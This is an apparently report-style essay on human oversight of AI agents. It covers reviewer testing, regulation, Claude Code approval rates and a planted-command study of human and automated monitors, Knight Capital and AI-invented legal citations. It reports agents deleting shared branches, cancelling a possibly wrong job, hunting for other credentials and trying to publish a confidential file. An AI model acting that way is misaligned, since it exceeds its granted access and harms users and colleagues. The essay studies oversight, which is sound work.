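Hidden test cases can measure an overseer's performance directly, as they could for radiologists. If an employer mixes 20 wrong outputs into a month's work and sets the pass mark at 16, a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors will pass about 96 per cent of the time, while one who catches half will pass less than 1 per cent of the time. One who catches 70 per cent still has about a one-in-four chance of passing, so the employer should repeat the test. The employer should also count how many correct outputs the reviewer rejects, because otherwise a reviewer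 who rejected everything would get full marks.

Time per case is easy to record, and a very short average can reveal inadequate review. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds was enough to show that its doctors were not reading files. A long average proves little, as with radiologists' reading times.

An inspector can test an overseer's authority with a drill, telling them on an ordinary working day that the system is failing and timing how long they take to stop it. If the overseer has to find a manager first, they lack the authority that Article 26 requires. The inspector should also check whether the employer penalises staff who override the system or fall behind because they read carefully.

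These measures could also fill part of the gap on fatigue. The Act already requires deployers to keep logs, and a provider could design them to record the time of each review and override. If reviewers catch most hidden errors early in a shift but far fewer in the sixth hour, the employer has good evidence that the shift is too long. Six months of logs is enough for that comparison but not for judging decisions whose results take years to appear, such as loans, so lenders should keep those records for longer.

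## People who approve the actions of software agents

The overseers in European law mostly judge one output at a time, such as a job application or a credit score. A software agent produces a stream of actions. It is an AI model connected to tools such as a command line, a web browser or a payment account. Given a goal, the model writes a plan, then repeatedly uses a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step until it finishes or gets stuck. An agent that fixes a bug might read forty files, change three of them, run the tests and publish the new version. One that books a trip might email a hotel and pay the deposit.

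Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several mundane mistakes from the company's log of incidents with Claude Code, its programming agent. A user asked it to "clean up old branches" (parallel copies of a program's code), and it started deleting the copies on the shared server. Another user told it to cancel a job, and it chose the one with the most similar name, which might have been a colleague's. In a third case, the agent hit a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials.

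The three main ways to supervise an agent are to approve each step before the agent takes it, to watch it work and interrupt when something looks wrong, and to review the finished work, perhaps hours later. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, however capable the model is. Reviewing afterwards suits code, because programmers can restore old versions, but it is little use for an email that has already reached a customer.

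### Binding rules and advice

No law in force in late 2026 appears to require a qualified or sober person to approve or watch the actions of a general-purpose software agent. A drunk person may lawfully tell one to answer their email and make purchases. Laws about particular activities still apply, so a competent professional must make any decision by a Californian insurer to refuse care, even if an agent prepared the file. The AI Act's duty to appoint competent overseers will apply only to high-risk uses, from December 2027.

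The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that almost every American state has adopted, lets "electronic agents" form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. Whoever deploys the agent is bound by what it agrees to. Its drafters had much simpler programs in mind, but the principle suits the new ones too.

Financial regulators have written more about agents than most other regulators. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) makes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. Its binding Rule 3110 requires every firm, whatever technology it uses, to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, only suggests that firms using agents "may wish to consider" measures such as human oversight, tracking of actions and limits on behaviour. A January 2026 article by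 a FINRA executive describes agents that execute trades and watch for fraud, but includes a disclaimer that it creates no new legal requirements (Ruppert, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*).

The law firm Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* goes further than FINRA's own statements, arguing that a firm's duties shift materially once software can act as well as write. That can be true even though the rule has not changed, because an agent that carries out a step in a customer's transaction is doing work that somebody at the firm already had to supervise.

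FINRA's next report came out on 7 December 2026. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that a quarter of member firms now use generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. FINRA suggests giving agents narrow access to systems and no access to trading, payments or account changes, keeping detailed logs, and establishing clear authority to shut an agent down. Most of these suggestions restrict the agent and barely address the condition of the person who approves its actions.

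Banks currently have less specific guidance on AI agents. In April 2026 three federal regulators replaced their guidance on the risks of models, the statistical tools that banks use to set prices and judge borrowers. According to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the new text sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that departs from it will not face criticism for that alone. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI as too "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks must still manage the risks of agents under the expectations that apply to all their activities, and that the regulators plan to ask for information about AI.

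Singapore has issued more detailed guidance on the human approver. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced a framework in January that "provides guidance", so companies don't have to follow it. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, and when an agent behaves unusually. It also recommends that organisations check whether approvers have the expertise to judge the action, how quickly they respond, and how often they say no.

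| Text | Binding? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Yes, for US brokerage firms | A supervisory system suited to the business |
| FINRA's reports on agents | No | Narrow access, logs, authority to shut the agent down |
| US bank regulators' model guidance | No | Nothing on agents, which it excludes |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | No | Approval of high-stakes and irreversible actions; checks on the approvers |

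### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file change and command, so users could not start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledged. Anthropic first reported that users approved 93 per cent of these prompts, and later put the figure at 97 per cent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

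A high approval rate proves little by itself, since careful users of a good agent would also approve nearly everything. IMDA treats a low refusal rate only as a possible sign of rubber-stamping.

The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, which suggests that they read when the content is worth reading. But a plan also contains more to disagree with than a one-line command, and many rejections are probably matters of taste.

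Better evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent once they had seen fifty or more prompts. Performance started much lower than in Mackworth's clock test and fell much more steeply.

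The company ran the same commands past "auto mode", a second AI model that checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. It blocked 89 per cent. The published totals are enough to reconstruct how the two overlapped:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

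If each command had needed approval from both a person and the automated check, 943 of the 1,053 would have been stopped, compared with 937 for the automated check alone, a difference of about half a percentage point. People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the software missed, or about one in twenty.

There are several reasons for caution. The testers had none of their own files at risk, and a programmer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. They also had to answer many routine prompts, and someone who saw only the few commands the software was unsure about might catch far more than one in twenty. Anthropic also sells the agent, which becomes more useful when people stop interrupting it.

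An earlier version of the software did less well on 52 real overreaching actions by agents that Anthropic's own staff were using, missing 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it. Anthropic accepts that switching to the automated check may be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

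It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison has the advantage of using real work, but it is much weaker evidence than the planted test because users chose their own mode, the sample contained only flagged sessions, and an AI model graded the harm.

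Many users had already stopped reviewing their agents' actions. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

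Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.

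Anthropic favours the hopeful reading that experienced users move from approving actions to watching the agent. The interruptions support this reading, because a user has to notice something and act in order to interrupt, but can click "yes" without thinking. However, users who have turned off the prompts can no longer refuse an action at one, so some of their interruptions may just replace refusals. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder work. Anthropic's breakdown of the reasons for interrupting is mixed. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32 per cent of interruptions, while 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

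The agent also stops itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. But like Waymo's cars, it will not ask when it is confident and wrong.

These figures come from one company's customers, and mostly from programming, where tests quickly show whether the work is good. A lawyer or accountant who watches an agent may have no equally easy way to tell.

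### Thirty-three minutes a day

Approving everything also takes time. Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and the user spends ten seconds on each request:

200 × 10 seconds = 2,000 seconds ≈ 33 minutes.

That is tolerable. With ten agents, which one programmer can now easily run, the total becomes 20,000 seconds, or more than five and a half hours. Over an eight-hour day, a request would arrive every 14 seconds, leaving the user little time for other work. Within 15 minutes, the user would pass fifty prompts, the point at which the testers had almost stopped catching anything.

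Asking only about irreversible actions changes this completely. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the actions its customers' agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, ten agents would produce

2,000 × 0.008 = 16 requests a day.

The user could spend two minutes on each and finish in 32 minutes, less time than one agent's prompts took before.

The saving is probably smaller in practice. The 0.8 per cent is a share of all actions, including harmless ones like reading a file, which many tools allow without approval. If irreversible actions made up 4 per cent of approval requests, there would be 80 a day, and spending two minutes on each would take 2 hours 40 minutes. An AI model also classified the actions from limited context, and it could not always tell a real action from a test. Somebody also has to decide which actions count as irreversible. For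 example, a wrong price on a website is easy to correct unless a thousand people have already bought at that price.

Dayos, a company whose methods IMDA describes, sorts its internal IT requests roughly as follows. An agent handles 60 per cent alone, mostly simple requests such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample of these every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

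Anthropic argues that lawmakers should not require human approval of every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic and the planted test both support it. A legislator who wants to slow the spread of agents could still choose such a rule for the friction it adds. But the rule would turn users into moral crumple zones, who take the blame for an agent's mistakes, because every click records that the person accepted the command, even if it was the 180th prompt of the day.

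### What trading law asks for

Stock markets have dealt with fast automated systems for much longer, and the law there is binding. EU rules that have applied since 2018 require an investment firm that trades by algorithm to employ enough staff with the skills to manage its systems. Those staff must understand the algorithms and how to monitor and test them, as well as the trading strategies and the firm's legal duties. While the algorithms are sending orders, the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor them in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of the event that triggers them. The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders.

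These rules require software to handle the steps that can't wait for a person. It must check each order against limits on price, value and volume before the order leaves the firm. If a strategy repeats itself more than a set number of times, the system must shut itself off until a designated person turns it back on. That person can take time to decide whether to restart it.

In the United States, FINRA has required the people primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm to register as securities traders since January 2017, along with those who supervise that work from day to day. They must pass an exam, mostly about the rules of trading. A junior programmer on the team doesn't have to register if someone else is primarily responsible. Registration doesn't show that a designer is well rested, but designers work over weeks and colleagues can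 check the result, so a bad night's sleep does much less damage than it would if they were supervising a self-driving car.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The account below is based on the 2013 order in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the firm $12 million.

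Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. In the days before the launch, a technician copied new software to only seven of the eight servers that sent out the firm's orders. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. The eighth server still held code called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

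From about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight's staff. The emails mentioned the order system and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When trading began, the eighth server treated customers' orders as instructions for Power Peg. It kept sending out orders without registering that it had already filled the customers' orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

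Qualified people were present throughout, but they did not know the cause of the problem, so they tried to fix it while the system kept trading. At one point they guessed, reasonably, that the new software was at fault and removed it from the seven servers that had it. Those servers then began to run Power Peg too, and the losses grew faster.

Knight tracked its positions with a tool that relied on a person to monitor it. The tool raised no alarm and did not display the firm's limits. An SEC rule already required brokers to have automatic controls that would block orders beyond a set amount of capital, and the SEC found that Knight's controls were inadequate. The SEC also faulted the annual certification that the rule requires from the chief executive.

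Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. An alert within five seconds, as the EU now requires, would have come when the loss was still below $1 million at that rate. Someone would then have had to stop all trading before investigating the cause, which requires a kill function and the authority to use it. A limit on repeated orders would not have needed a person to act. Better staff might have noticed the emails, but having a second technician review the installation on the day it was done would have cost far less, and the technician would have had hours to do it.

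The case applies well to software agents, except that their errors may be harder to detect. A simple counter can detect an error repeated four million times, as Power Peg's was, but not a single strange decision by an agent. At Anthropic, for example, auto mode once blocked an agent that tried to publish a confidential file because the normal upload had failed.

### A lawyer's name on the filing

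US federal courts have a different kind of presence requirement. A lawyer must sign each filing, or the litigant must if they have no lawyer. Under Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules, the signer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the claims.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury case in New York, a filing cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz had done the research but was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca had the right licence but had not read the cases, so his signature added nothing to the quality of the work. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the invented decisions after the other side and the court questioned them.

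The licence did not prevent the error, but it made responsibility easier to settle. The court did not need to establish how the model worked, whether OpenAI had warned its users properly or who had typed the question. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, prosecutors took more than two years to decide whom to charge. Blaming the lawyer is also fairer than most blame of this kind, because a lawyer, unlike Uber's operator or a programmer on the 180th prompt, has hours or days to look up a citation and needs only a legal database.

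The rule has worked less well as a deterrent. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court dealt with AI-invented material. It held more than 700 decisions by the end of 2025 and was growing by several a day. Extrapolating at four a day, it would have passed 2,000 by December 2026. The total overstates lawyers' failures because many of the filings came from people without a lawyer, but it also omits inventions that no judge noticed. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over false citations, after concluding that fines and embarrassment were not working.

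The total could grow even if sanctions work, since far more lawyers now use AI and courts handle millions of filings. The penalty may well have made most lawyers check their citations. Still, a court could prevent nearly all of these errors by running each citation through a database when the filing arrives, which takes seconds and does not rely on lawyers fearing a fine.

### Starting an agent and going to sleep

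Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review the results in the morning. Nobody would call the engineers unfit for sleeping while the agents run. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani describes a shift from relying on checks by a person, who may need to sleep, to relying on evidence the agent produces, such as passing tests and screenshots.

The person who starts the agent still has to be fit enough to describe the task clearly and decide what it may access or change. The person who reviews the work has to be alert enough to find what is wrong with it. In between, their condition doesn't matter as long as the agent can handle getting no answer. IMDA recommends that the system refuse an action by default when it needs approval and cannot reach the supervisor, like a car that pulls over when nobody responds. Similarly, Claude Code exits if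 it is running with no user to ask and the automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total. But an agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable until morning, so the task has to include a safe place to stop.

Limits on what the agent can do seem to protect people better than rules about who is watching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent with access to a company's bank account attempts one wrong payment of $5,000 every 50 nights. The expected loss is $100 a night. A reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of bad actions, as the testers did, reduces it to about $86. A bank limit of $200 a night, which works even if the owner is asleep or drunk, reduces it to at most $4.

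The limit has to cover the night's total, because an agent could otherwise split a large payment into small ones. The agent also has to be unable to bypass it. A model may misread or lose track of an instruction not to spend more than $200, and an agent that searches for spare credentials may get past weak access controls. IMDA therefore prefers controls that the system enforces to instructions in a prompt. One of its examples is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues a digital authorisation that fixes which records the agent may use and the largest total it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything beyond that.

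Limits also have drawbacks. The $200 limit will block a legitimate $300 purchase, and a company that has to raise it every week will soon raise it to $50,000. People who control a limit that annoys them also tend to loosen it, and half of Claude Code's command-line users had written broad approval rules. Employers can prevent individual users from changing their limits. For people who work for themselves, the software could delay any increase. British online gambling rules let customers lower a deposit limit at once, but an increase takes effect only after 24 hours. An agent's spending limit could work the same way, which would prevent someone who had been drinking at home from raising it immediately, without requiring a breath test.

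If legislators want a qualified human involved, the person who sets an agent's permissions is a better candidate than the person who answers its prompts. Trading law already takes this approach to the designers of algorithms. For agents that can move other people's money or delete other people's data, a similar rule could require a named, competent person to set the limits and a second to check them before the agent starts. Both would need to be alert and sober for perhaps half an hour, at a time they choose.
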